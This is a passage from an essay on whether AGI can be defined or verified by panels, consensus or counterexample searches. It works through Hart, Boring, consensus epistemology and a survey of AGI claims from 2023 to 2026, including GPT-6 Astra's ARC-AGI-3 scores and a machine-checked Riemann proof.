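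Most of the judge's discretion is in choosing the task. Once a system has spent two days taking calls for an insurance company, the judge can compare how many complaints it and a trained operator resolved. That makes the verdict easier to check than a panel's opinion on whether AGI exists. But a judge could favour either result by choosing work that suits the system, such as call-centre work, or work it was known to do badly. Ng wanted the test to reduce hype about AGI, which is a worthy aim but also a reason for somebody else to appoint the judges.

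A single trial is also weak evidence of generality. A system that could do 90 per cent of the jobs a judge might set would pass one randomly chosen trial 90 per cent of the time, but it would pass ten in a row only 35 per cent of the time, and fifty in a row about once in 200 attempts. The judges would not need to vote in such a series, because each would set a different job. Organisers could require success in every job without giving any one judge a veto over the meaning of "AGI". The organisers would have to exclude jobs that hardly any skilled person could learn in a few days, or judges could reintroduce an unreasonable standard through the jobs they set.

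### Two votes about Pluto

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would vote on whether AGI exists, using a given definition. Judges could instead vote on the definition. The International Astronomical Union voted on both kinds of question in one afternoon at its Prague assembly in August 2006, when it defined "planet" and classified Pluto as a dwarf planet.

Members of the International Astronomical Union first voted, by a large majority, that a planet of the solar system must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. They then agreed, by 237 votes to 157, that Pluto was a dwarf planet under this definition. The definition was a choice about how to use a word. Astronomers could have chosen differently without getting any fact about Pluto wrong, and an earlier draft, which did not require a clear orbit,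 would have given the solar system twelve planets. Once they had chosen a definition, whether Pluto met it was a question of fact. Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies, so a majority that voted to call its orbit clear would have been mistaken.

Disagreements are easier to understand when judges vote separately on the definition of AGI and on whether a system meets it. A judge who says that GPT-6 Astra isn't AGI might reject the charter's definition, or might accept it but deny that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. If the panel returns only a single "no", readers can't tell which reason was more common.

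Even when members vote separately on the definition and the case, the case may influence which definition they choose. Everyone in Prague knew how each proposal would affect Pluto, and some members surely voted accordingly. A panel on AGI could reduce this problem by choosing its definition before anyone had built a system that might meet it. But an early definition may become outdated, like a rule that mentions the Loebner Prize, which is no longer awarded.

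The vote did not end the argument either. Only 424 of the union's roughly 9,000 members voted, and about 300 scientists soon signed a petition saying they would not use the new definition. In 2007 the House of Representatives in New Mexico, where Pluto's discoverer, Clyde Tombaugh, had lived and taught, declared that Pluto was a planet whenever it passed through the state's night skies. But the union had authority over official names and catalogues, and Pluto received a minor-planet number within weeks of the vote.

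### What a verdict can settle

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a game whose players keep their own score and then appoint an official scorer. The scorer's rulings are final, and they determine who wins. But the game still has a scoring rule, so a final ruling can be wrong. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. In that game the scorer cannot make a mistake, and the players can learn from the score only what the scorer decided.

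If judges have a criterion, they are like the scorer in Hart's ordinary game, whose ruling is final even when it is mistaken. Had the OpenAI–Microsoft panel verified AGI, the revenue payments would have ended even if its members had misjudged the system. The contract would have obliged the two companies to accept the result, but not workers or rival laboratories. VentureBeat asked what it meant for half a dozen people to decide whether AGI had arrived "for OpenAI, and therefore, the world". Legally, they were deciding only which technology Microsoft could use, though the rest of the world might have believed them.

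A panel of judges can settle the consequences that people have agreed to attach to its verdict, which can be valuable. When two people who will never agree about AGI bet on it, having a referee matters more than whether the referee is right. In many other cases, people can tie the consequences to something simpler, as OpenAI and Microsoft now do with calendar dates. Judges are most useful where no simple measure exists and someone still has to pay a bet, award a prize or resolve a forecast.

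How much outsiders can learn from a panel's verdict depends on the work behind it. If the panel published its definition of AGI, the trials it ran and the dissenting judges' reasons, outsiders could check whether the system met the definition and decide whether they accepted that definition. With only a vote of seven to two in favour, they would have to trust the majority's idea of AGI without knowing what it was.

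## Whether a test by agreement must be circular

Judges can have an idea of AGI only if the word means something to them before they vote. Suppose a contract defined AGI as "any system that a majority of the panel agrees is AGI" and gave no other criterion. A judge who read the contract to find out what to look for would learn only that she had to work out whether most of her colleagues thought the system was AGI. Her colleagues, following the same definition, would need to know what she thought. If she replaced the final "AGI" in the definition with its meaning, she would get "any system that a majority of the panel agrees is a system that a majority of the panel agrees is AGI", which still contains the word.

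A definition is circular if it uses the term it should explain. Under this definition, no fact about the system counts for or against a "yes". The judges could still vote, and their vote could have legal effects, as in Hart's game of scorer's discretion. In practice they would probably rely on an idea of AGI they already had, and that idea would be the working definition, not the vote. The no-dispute test has the same problem if its supporters offer it as the meaning of "AGI".

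### What the tests test

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test," a famous definition that looks just as circular. But an intelligence test consists of questions and an answer key, so somebody who had never heard the word "intelligence" could give the test and mark it. Judges asked "Is this AGI?" can't answer without knowing what the term means.

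Boring was writing during a public quarrel about intelligence tests. Army psychologists had reported that the average American had a mental age of about fourteen, which alarmed many readers. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, had objected that an intelligence test is not like a foot rule, which measures length, something people have learned to isolate in any object, whether a soldier or a brick. Boring agreed that the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader than a test score, and he wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical term. He offered his definition as a narrow starting point for psychologists to keep until observation allowed them to extend it.

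Boring already had evidence that people's scores changed little when they retook a test, and that a different test showed approximately the same differences between people. He inferred that the tests had a common factor, which he compared to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. He also thought the definition made the army's result less alarming. If intelligence in this sense stops growing at about fourteen, that is no more worrying than people reaching their full height at about twenty. They go on gaining knowledge and skill, and some army surgeons who had scored badly were competent.

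A panel could copy Boring's method. We could define "panel-AGI" as whatever a particular panel approves under a particular procedure, and let each member vote on their own understanding of the word. We could then check whether the panel gives the same answer a month later, whether a second panel agrees, and whether the approved systems do better at unfamiliar jobs than the rejected ones. If so, the panel is measuring something. But Boring had scores from a very large number of people, while a panel on AGI would have perhaps a few dozen systems to compare, nearly all of them clear failures, and its first "yes" would be a single case.

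### Who counts as reasonable

Even if "AGI" has an independent meaning, the no-dispute test can become circular if supporters use disagreement to decide who is "reasonable". Suppose 88 of the 100 people who examined a system say it is AGI, and supporters call the other 12 unreasonable for denying something so obvious. Agreement among reasonable people is then complete, but it would also be complete if 30 had said yes and 70 had said no. The test is worthless if a system passes it however people vote.

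To avoid this, we need marks of reasonableness that somebody could apply without knowing how a person had voted. Here are some candidates:

- The person said before the trial what result would change their mind, and has kept to it.
- People on the other side accept the person's description of what the system did.
- The person would hold the same fault against a human being.
- The person would give the same verdict if a different company had built the system.

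Stating one's conditions in advance, as Dreyfus did, is the easiest of these to check. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that he did not think it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He added that he would be persuaded if people could no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

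The marks have to apply to both sides. An enthusiast who would have said yes whatever the system did is as useless to the test as a critic who would always have said no. Suppose that 88 of a hundred people vote yes and 12 vote no. A referee who cannot see the votes applies the marks to everyone, and disqualifies 20 who said yes and 5 who said no. The count is then 68 to 7, and the system fails. If the referee had instead disqualified all 12 critics, the system would have passed. That pass would be informative because the same procedure could have failed the system.

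Two people with all four marks could still disagree, for example about whether to compare a system with an average adult or an expert.

### Agreement as evidence

The simplest way to escape the circle in "AGI" is to treat agreement as a proxy rather than a definition. Each judge checks the system against a definition that doesn't mention agreement, such as the one in OpenAI's charter. If the judges between them hold every acceptable definition, their agreement is a strong proxy, for the reasons given in the supervaluationist argument. But supporters can then no longer avoid defining AGI, because they depend on a whole collection of definitions. They also have to show that the judges agree because the system meets those definitions and not for some other reason.

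Philosophers of science have the same difficulty with agreement among scientists. Aviezer Tucker proposed three conditions under which shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus, which Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, sets out and criticises:

- Nobody has coerced the people who agree. Soviet biologists endorsed Trofim Lysenko's theories partly because dissenters risked the Gulag.
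- They have no interest, ideology or bias in common that would explain their agreement.
- There are enough of them to make a coincidence unlikely.

Miller replies that different biases can push different people towards the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential paper had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to show that the consensus was wrong. People could agree that AGI has arrived for equally varied reasons. An investor might welcome that verdict because share prices would rise, and a campaigner because governments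 would take the dangers seriously. Their agreement would not show that the system was AGI, even though they had no bias in common.

Miller's own conditions are that people mean the same thing by the claim, that several kinds of evidence seem to support it, and that the people who agree are socially diverse. He defends the last condition by imagining a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by chemical and epidemiological studies that all turn out to have been funded by tobacco companies. The variety of the evidence would no longer reassure us, and we would want researchers without ties to the industry to agree. Miller reports in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, a survey of the field, that the philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees, because he thinks rigorous methods of assessing evidence can serve the same purpose as diversity.

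AI research has a mild version of the tobacco problem. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to the test data while developing o3. The model's good score may be genuine, but the same result from a sceptic with no connection to OpenAI, using new problems, would add more to the evidence than another test funded by the company.

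Miller's condition about shared meaning is harder to satisfy, because the judges are supposed to hold different definitions. Some agreements depend on such differences. Miller cites the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where delegates accepted a joint document partly because each could interpret phrases such as "reproductive rights" in their own way. Another of his examples suggests a solution. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same equations, so Miller limits their consensus to what the equations express.

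Judges of AGI could do something similar by publishing their definitions and each checking the system against every definition. Nine judges with nine definitions would then give 81 answers instead of nine. If all 81 were yes, the judges would agree that the system meets all nine definitions, a claim that has a single meaning and can be stated without the word "AGI".

### Judges who follow one another

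Agreement among many judges also loses its value if most of them are copying. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose view Miller discusses, argued that a second person's agreement adds something only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If a guru's thousand followers would repeat whatever he told them, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right.

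Suppose a judge says yes to 90 per cent of systems that are AGI and to 20 per cent of systems that aren't. One "yes" multiplies the odds that a system is AGI by 4.5. Ten such judges who independently say yes multiply the odds by about 3.4 million. If nine of them just follow the first, the odds rise only by a factor of 4.5.

Miller thinks Goldman demands too much independence, because people often reach a better answer by discussing a question than they would alone. Judges can get the benefits of both independence and discussion by recording a private verdict, discussing the question, and then voting again. Judges who change their verdict can then explain which argument persuaded them.

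But independent judges will rarely be unanimous. In Miller's example, 100 people each have a 95 per cent chance of believing something. More than 90 of them will believe it about 97 per cent of the time, but all 100 will believe it only 0.6 per cent of the time. Finnur Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a large majority with a few dissenters is often better evidence than no dissent. People conform most strongly when everyone around them agrees, so unanimity suggests that some experts have adopted the majority's opinion without examining the evidence. In the early twentieth century, several French physicists reported observing "N-rays", which do not exist, after an eminent colleague claimed to have discovered them.

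This could affect a verdict on AGI. Suppose 100 experts judge whether a system is AGI. There is a 90 per cent chance that they judge independently, in which case each is right 95 per cent of the time. There is a 10 per cent chance that they all follow an early majority, which is right 80 per cent of the time. If the system is AGI, the chance of a unanimous "yes" is about 8.5 per cent, nearly all of it from the case in which they follow one another. If the system isn't AGI, the chance is 2 per cent, so a unanimous "yes" is only about four times as likely when the system is AGI. A vote of 95 to 5 for "yes" has a 16 per cent chance if the system is AGI and practically no chance if it isn't, because 95 independent experts would have to make the same mistake. Real experts share some sources of error, so no real vote would be as conclusive as this.

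This is a serious problem for a test that requires every reasonable person to agree. Dellsén excludes questions on which experts are hardly ever wrong, such as whether the Earth is round, so supporters of the test can reply that a sufficiently capable system would be just as obvious. That may be true of the all-round system. For anything less obvious, the existence of a few dissenters should not be enough to prevent a positive verdict. It matters more whether they have an objection that the other judges can't answer.

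Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that a crowd's behaviour may reveal little about its members. He gave each person a threshold, meaning the number of others who have to act before that person will. In his example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot by breaking a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

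If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends after the first person breaks a window, because nobody else will act after seeing only one rioter. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one deranged troublemaker.

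Suppose the 100 people are AI researchers, each deciding whether to say publicly that a certain system is AGI. Those who say so early risk looking gullible, and the risk falls as others join them. Two groups with almost identical members could then examine the same system, and everyone in one group would announce that AGI had arrived while only one person in the other did. The result would also be easy to manipulate. Two researchers in the second group have a threshold of 2. If the system's maker paid one of them to endorse it, two people would be in favour, so the other would join, followed by the remaining 97 one at a time.

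Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that such cascades become less sensitive to small changes if individuals behave slightly at random. A researcher who spoke up on impulse could fill the gap that stopped the second group. That would make the outcome more predictable, but not necessarily better evidence. Real thresholds would presumably fall as systems improved, so a wave of endorsements would still be some evidence about the system, but one person might make it start years early or late. If the researchers gave their opinions at the same time in sealed ballots, nobody could wait for anyone else, and the two groups would give almost the same result, since they differ by only one member.

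### Whether AGI is like a colour

Another way to keep agreement as the test is to treat "AGI" like "red". On one view of colour, a tomato is red if and only if it looks red to people with normal sight in daylight. Philosophers including Mark Johnston, Philip Pettit and Crispin Wright have developed theories of such concepts, which they call response-dependent. Michael Wheeler's *Deceptive Appearances* (2020) gives a general form: a thing has the property if and only if observers of a specified kind judge, in specified conditions, that it does, and we can know that this equivalence holds without experiments. The account of the tomato uses "red" twice, but this isn't a problem, because a tomato can look red to a child who has never thought about a definition.

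Intelligence might be response-dependent too. Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Diane Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, interprets Turing as saying that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game on any topic. On her reading, this is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail. *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contrasts this interpretation with one on which success in the game is only evidence about the machine. The second interpretation is closer to treating agreement as a proxy.

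Anyone who defines a property by observers' responses has to specify the observers and conditions without making the definition trivial. Wheeler cites Wright's warning against "whatever-it-takes" formulations, in which the right observers are the ones who get the answer right. The claim that a system is AGI if and only if perfectly accurate judges say it is AGI is true but tells us nothing. Deciding who counts as reasonable by their verdict has the same fault. Proudfoot's account avoids this because we can find an average interrogator and arrange a conversation without first knowing whether the machine thinks.

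But her kind of definition leaves no room for the observers to be wrong. That seems acceptable for colour, where if a tomato looks red to everyone with normal sight in daylight, no later discovery could show that it had been green all along. Later discoveries do matter for AGI, because a system could impress every interrogator for two hours and turn out the next day to have forgotten them all. We could extend the trial to a month or a year, and add unfamiliar jobs, until no important weakness could escape notice. But then whether the system counted as AGI would depend on its abilities, and the observers would only be reporting them.

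The comparison with colour works better for the cut-off than for the abilities. Whether a party is too loud arguably depends on what the neighbours think, even though its volume in decibels does not. Similarly, our judgment might help settle how quickly a system must learn to fill in a tax form to count as having human breadth, but it has no effect on how quickly the system learns. A response-dependent account could therefore explain why people have some say over where AGI begins, but their agreement is still no substitute for finding out what a system can do.

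### Whether AGI is like money or art

Some things exist because people accept them. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle argued that a piece of paper is money only because people collectively treat it as money. He noted that this sounds circular and replied that we can describe money's role without using the word "money". People use something to pay debts, store wealth and set prices, and a piece of paper is money because they accept it in that role.

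George Dickie gave a similar account of art. In *Art and the Aesthetic* (1974), he proposed that an artefact becomes a work of art when someone acting on behalf of the art world gives it the status of a candidate for appreciation. This would explain how Marcel Duchamp could make a urinal a work of art in 1917 by submitting it to an exhibition, without reshaping it. In *The Art Circle* (1984), Dickie openly defined art and its institutions in terms of one another, and argued that this circularity was harmless because we learn about them together.

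Acceptance can give a thing rights, duties and a price, but not new abilities. A banknote would no longer buy anything if everyone stopped accepting it, but the all-round system would still learn an unfamiliar job as fast as a good recruit if everyone denied that it was AGI. A chess program would still only be able to play chess, even if the whole world accepted it as AGI.

A few kinds of work are exceptions. A system might write better legal judgments than any judge, but they would bind nobody until the law gave it authority. Likewise, a country could prevent a system from doing a doctor's whole job by refusing to license it, however accurate its diagnoses were. Whether a system can outperform people at most economically valuable work may therefore depend slightly on what people allow it to do. But people would have to accept it as a judge or a doctor for it to do those jobs, whether or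 not they called it AGI.

The parties to an agreement can treat AGI as a status. OpenAI and Microsoft could have created a category of "AGI for the purposes of this contract" and described its role by listing the payments and licences that would end, without using the term "AGI", just as Searle described the role of money without using the word "money". The panel's "yes" would then have put a system in that category, just as a registrar makes a couple married. But because the panel's decision would itself have made the verdict true, nobody could have learned from it whether the system would be any good at a new job.

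### A search for counterexamples

Chollet's condition replaces people's opinions with the results of a search. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, ARC Prize calls the condition an "observational definition" and adds the converse, that AGI has not arrived while people can still find problems that humans can solve and AI cannot. We can apply this by checking whether people can do a task and whether the system can, without first deciding whether the system is AGI, so the test is not circular.

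One good counterexample outweighs any number of endorsements. If a thousand experts say that a system is AGI, but a schoolteacher finds a puzzle that her class can do and the system can't, the experts are wrong. Hassabis similarly proposes that several hundred experts look for an obvious flaw, but Chollet also specifies what counts as a flaw.

A search that finds no counterexample is less decisive than one that does, and its value depends on how hard people looked. If we could draw tasks at random from all those that are easy for people, and a system succeeded at 300 in a row, we could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail at no more than about 1 per cent of the rest. That could still leave thousands of tasks it couldn't do. People who deliberately look for weaknesses should find them faster than random sampling would, but only if they have access to the system and a reason to keep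 trying. Its makers would also have to leave it unchanged during the search. Otherwise, they could train it on each counterexample as it appeared without fixing the underlying weakness.

Someone also has to decide what "easy for people" means. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, reports that typical people scored 60 per cent on average, and that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. If a task counts as easy whenever two people have done it, a system has to match the combined abilities of everyone who took part, and the average participant would fail. Using only tasks that, say, nine in ten adults can do would be fairer. But a system could pass that version without being able to work as a surgeon or an accountant, since most adults can't either. The search would then support the claim that the system was AGI by the standard of an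 ordinary adult, but it would not test the definition in OpenAI's charter.

Tasks can also be easy for people for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Most people can tell by smell whether milk has gone off. A machine with no sense of smell can't, but few people would deny that it was AGI for that reason alone. Other failures are trivial. Science News mentions models that answered doctoral-level questions but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Taken literally, the criterion implies that a system with every other human ability is not AGI if it has one such weakness. People have odd weaknesses too, such as being fooled by optical illusions, and we do not conclude that they lack general intelligence.

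The criterion is therefore too strict to be a definition, but it makes a good proxy test. A system that survives a long, well-funded search with a fair standard of "easy" is very likely to have abilities as broad as an ordinary adult's. A system that fails may have them too, so we would have to judge how much the counterexamples matter. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained to Science News that nothing about Chollet's puzzles is general because they are "so specific and weird". That is a fair objection to treating a high score on them as a sign of AGI, but it is weaker against an open search, because anyone who thinks the puzzles are weird can propose a more ordinary task.

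A search can also give some warning, whereas agreement cannot until it is complete. If people record how much work each new counterexample takes to find, they can see the amount rise from an afternoon for one person to a year for a team. This would not predict a date, but people preparing for AGI could act on the trend before the search stopped finding counterexamples altogether.

The no-dispute test could use the same kind of evidence to decide whose denials count. A critic's denial would count only if the critic produced either a task that ordinary people can do and the system can't, or a definition that a human could meet and the system doesn't. If a critic said the system could not follow a story with more than four characters, the judges would give the same story to the system and to some ten-year-olds.

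## What the disputes of 2023 to 2026 have followed

Critics have pointed to failures of this kind since 2023, and the failures have become harder to find. In 2023 they noted that language models invented facts when writing a short biography. In January 2026 one of them cited a model that could not run a vending machine at a profit. The critics concluded "not AGI" both times, so counting the people who said yes and no would not have revealed the change. tangerine's argument is based on the assumption that people start to disagree because machines are getting close to AGI. We can check this by asking what each system could do when a dispute began, who took part, what they meant by AGI and what they stood to gain.

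### From "sparks" to a billion-dollar company

In March 2023 researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and thought it could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete AGI. That October Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive, and Peter Norvig, who had directed research there, wrote that AGI had already arrived. They claimed that the leading models were competent at "pretty much any" task involving information, provided that someone could put it into words and measure the result. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus recalls that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that the models still made things up in biographies and could not play chess at grandmaster level without illegal moves. These were good counterexamples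 to such a broad claim, and anyone could check them.

By early 2026 people on both sides thought claims of AGI were becoming more common. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, said Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI systems taking over the world, disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She gave running a vending machine as an example of useful mental work the model could not do. She thought the underlying problem was that AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. But she did not find the question very interesting, and she tries to avoid the term "AGI".

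Cotra proposed a different milestone, a population of AI systems that could keep running and growing in number if all humans died. The systems would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots that do these jobs. She thought this more likely than not within ten years, and guessed that many people who say we already have AGI would find that forecast crazy. Even this concrete milestone has borderline cases, because Cotra expects a period when people still do a few jobs in the supply chain and nobody is sure whether the AI systems could keep running without them.

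That same month the novelist Robin Sloan announced that AGI was here (quoted in Willison 2026). Sloan's criterion was generality. Earlier systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, each had one purpose, and language models do not. Neither Sloan's livelihood nor Ball's obviously depended on the answer. But Sloan's standard is so lenient that language models from several years earlier might also meet it.

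In February *Nature* published a comment by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, four academics at the University of California, San Diego. Its title asked whether AI already had human-level intelligence and answered that the evidence was clear. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, says that the four counted success in the Turing test as part of that evidence. It argues that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, for example, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds also succeeded with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people. In a more recent experiment, language models often rated news sources as human judges did, but gave confident ratings when there was little evidence and people held back.

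These examples show that a good score on one task can be misleading. But the researchers discovered the models' overconfidence by looking at more of their behaviour, so the examples don't show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. If a machine did as well as people at every task, including unfamiliar ones, it would have human breadth even if it worked quite differently inside. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but this is weaker evidence because the figure depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

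Later that month, the programmer Gordon Worley wrote *AGI is Here* after two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. He thought that in 2018 he would have required an AGI to reason, plan, achieve goals and be flexible enough to attempt most human tasks. He called the new models "minimum viable AGI", meaning just general enough to deserve the label. They could not make a peanut butter sandwich, but he attributed this to the equipment around them. He had not written the four criteria down in 2018, so nobody can check whether he would have chosen them then.

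In the comments on *AGI is Here*, Worley said that people so far seemed mostly to agree. A reader replied that he completely disagreed but had not thought it worth saying, which shows the problem with counting silence as assent. Other readers objected that the models were much less competent outside programming.

Worley hoped that his announcement would alarm people into acting on the risks of AI. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, also wants to warn people, and for that reason thinks we should not say that AGI is here. People who hear that it has arrived, and see life going on much as before, may conclude that it doesn't matter much. Todd also compared the models of early 2026 with four prominent definitions and found that they met none. Worley and Todd gave opposite answers partly because they disagreed about how the public would react.

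In March 2026, Jensen Huang declared for the first time that AGI had arrived. Lex Fridman had suggested on his podcast that an AGI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and asked Huang whether this was five, ten or twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang said. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports his caveats. Huang pointed out that Fridman had not said the company had to be worth a billion dollars forever. He imagined an AI agent creating an instant success, but admitted that people often lose interest in such things after a couple of months. He put the odds of 100,000 agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

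With those caveats, Huang was claiming only that an AI could briefly run something that investors valued at $1 billion. A passing fashion could produce that valuation. Huang also had a financial interest in the answer, because his company sells the chips that AI runs on. Days earlier he had said he would be deeply alarmed if an engineer earning $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 worth of AI a year.

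### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The largest dispute began on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and Greg Brockman welcomed people to "the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this was a claim about history. Brockman suggested that people might look back on Astra as the beginning of the era, just as the first smartphone could begin the smartphone era without having every later feature. If so, nobody can confirm or refute his claim yet.

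Three days later Huang posted that AGI had arrived, this time without defining it. He credited Astra, said that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and promised another 400,000. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that he did not mention the billion-dollar company. She also quoted the financial analyst Gil Luria, who said that Astra's ability to build one was still hypothetical.

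According to Forrester, Marcus complained that Huang had neither defined AGI nor supported his claim, and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. The head of a cryptocurrency company called Huang the "most credible referee", presumably because he knows the industry. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's post.

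Forrester, a firm that sells research and advice to businesses, agreed with Huang's conclusion but not with his method. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and had predicted that a "competent" first stage would arrive between 2026 and 2030. It now judged that Astra had reached that stage, but only barely. By its own account, Astra barely met the threshold for two of the three abilities. Its collaboration was weak, and it lost whatever it had learned when the session ended. Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria beforehand, but it applied them generously.

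AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. OpenAI had reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4 per cent on a benchmark called AutomationBench. Many of the proposed tests had no result for Astra. The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI had announced a possible solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but an unreleased and more capable model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to check it.

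### One model, two scores

Both sides used Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that let it keep its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why the set-up matters so much. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent in the standard set-up. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. The software also deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

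ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results in both set-ups. ARC Prize tested the model at every level of reasoning effort that OpenAI lets users choose.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

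Memory made more difference than effort, as Astra did better on the lowest effort setting with its memory than on the highest without it. The comparison that spread most widely after the launch, Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent, was misleading because Sol had used the standard set-up. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

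Astra's 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up was probably no worse than a typical person's score, though people also misread it as a failure to match human beings. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. Astra's results come from a different, mostly private set, so we can't compare the figures exactly. In the other set-up, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

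The people in the study could remember their reasoning, so the higher score comes from conditions more like theirs. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark in the standard set-up too, which Astra could not do. That seems demanding, since the human testers did not have to forget their plans after every move.

ARC Prize called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence. This was consistent with its statement when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not be proof. Reported results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also give good reason not to rest the case for Astra on its 99.9 per cent score. Strands Agents, which makes software of this kind, claims to have raised Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent, and The Next Web reports that Nvidia's software took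 the same model through every level. If the score were enough for AGI, Opus 5 would have been AGI too, which Huang had not claimed.

### A proof in November

The next large argument started with mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Inc. Russia reported that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of independent checks by November 27, and that the proof had passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, had not yet recognised the proof.

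Alpöge's interest in promoting his employer's product matters little here, because a computer can check the proof. His account of how they found it is harder to check. In the letter quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he guided Claude to the right starting point and Claude then left him far behind. OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to be highly autonomous, so anyone applying it would want to know how much that guidance contributed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) surveyed that month's results and concluded that human researchers still chose the problems and supplied the first strategies.

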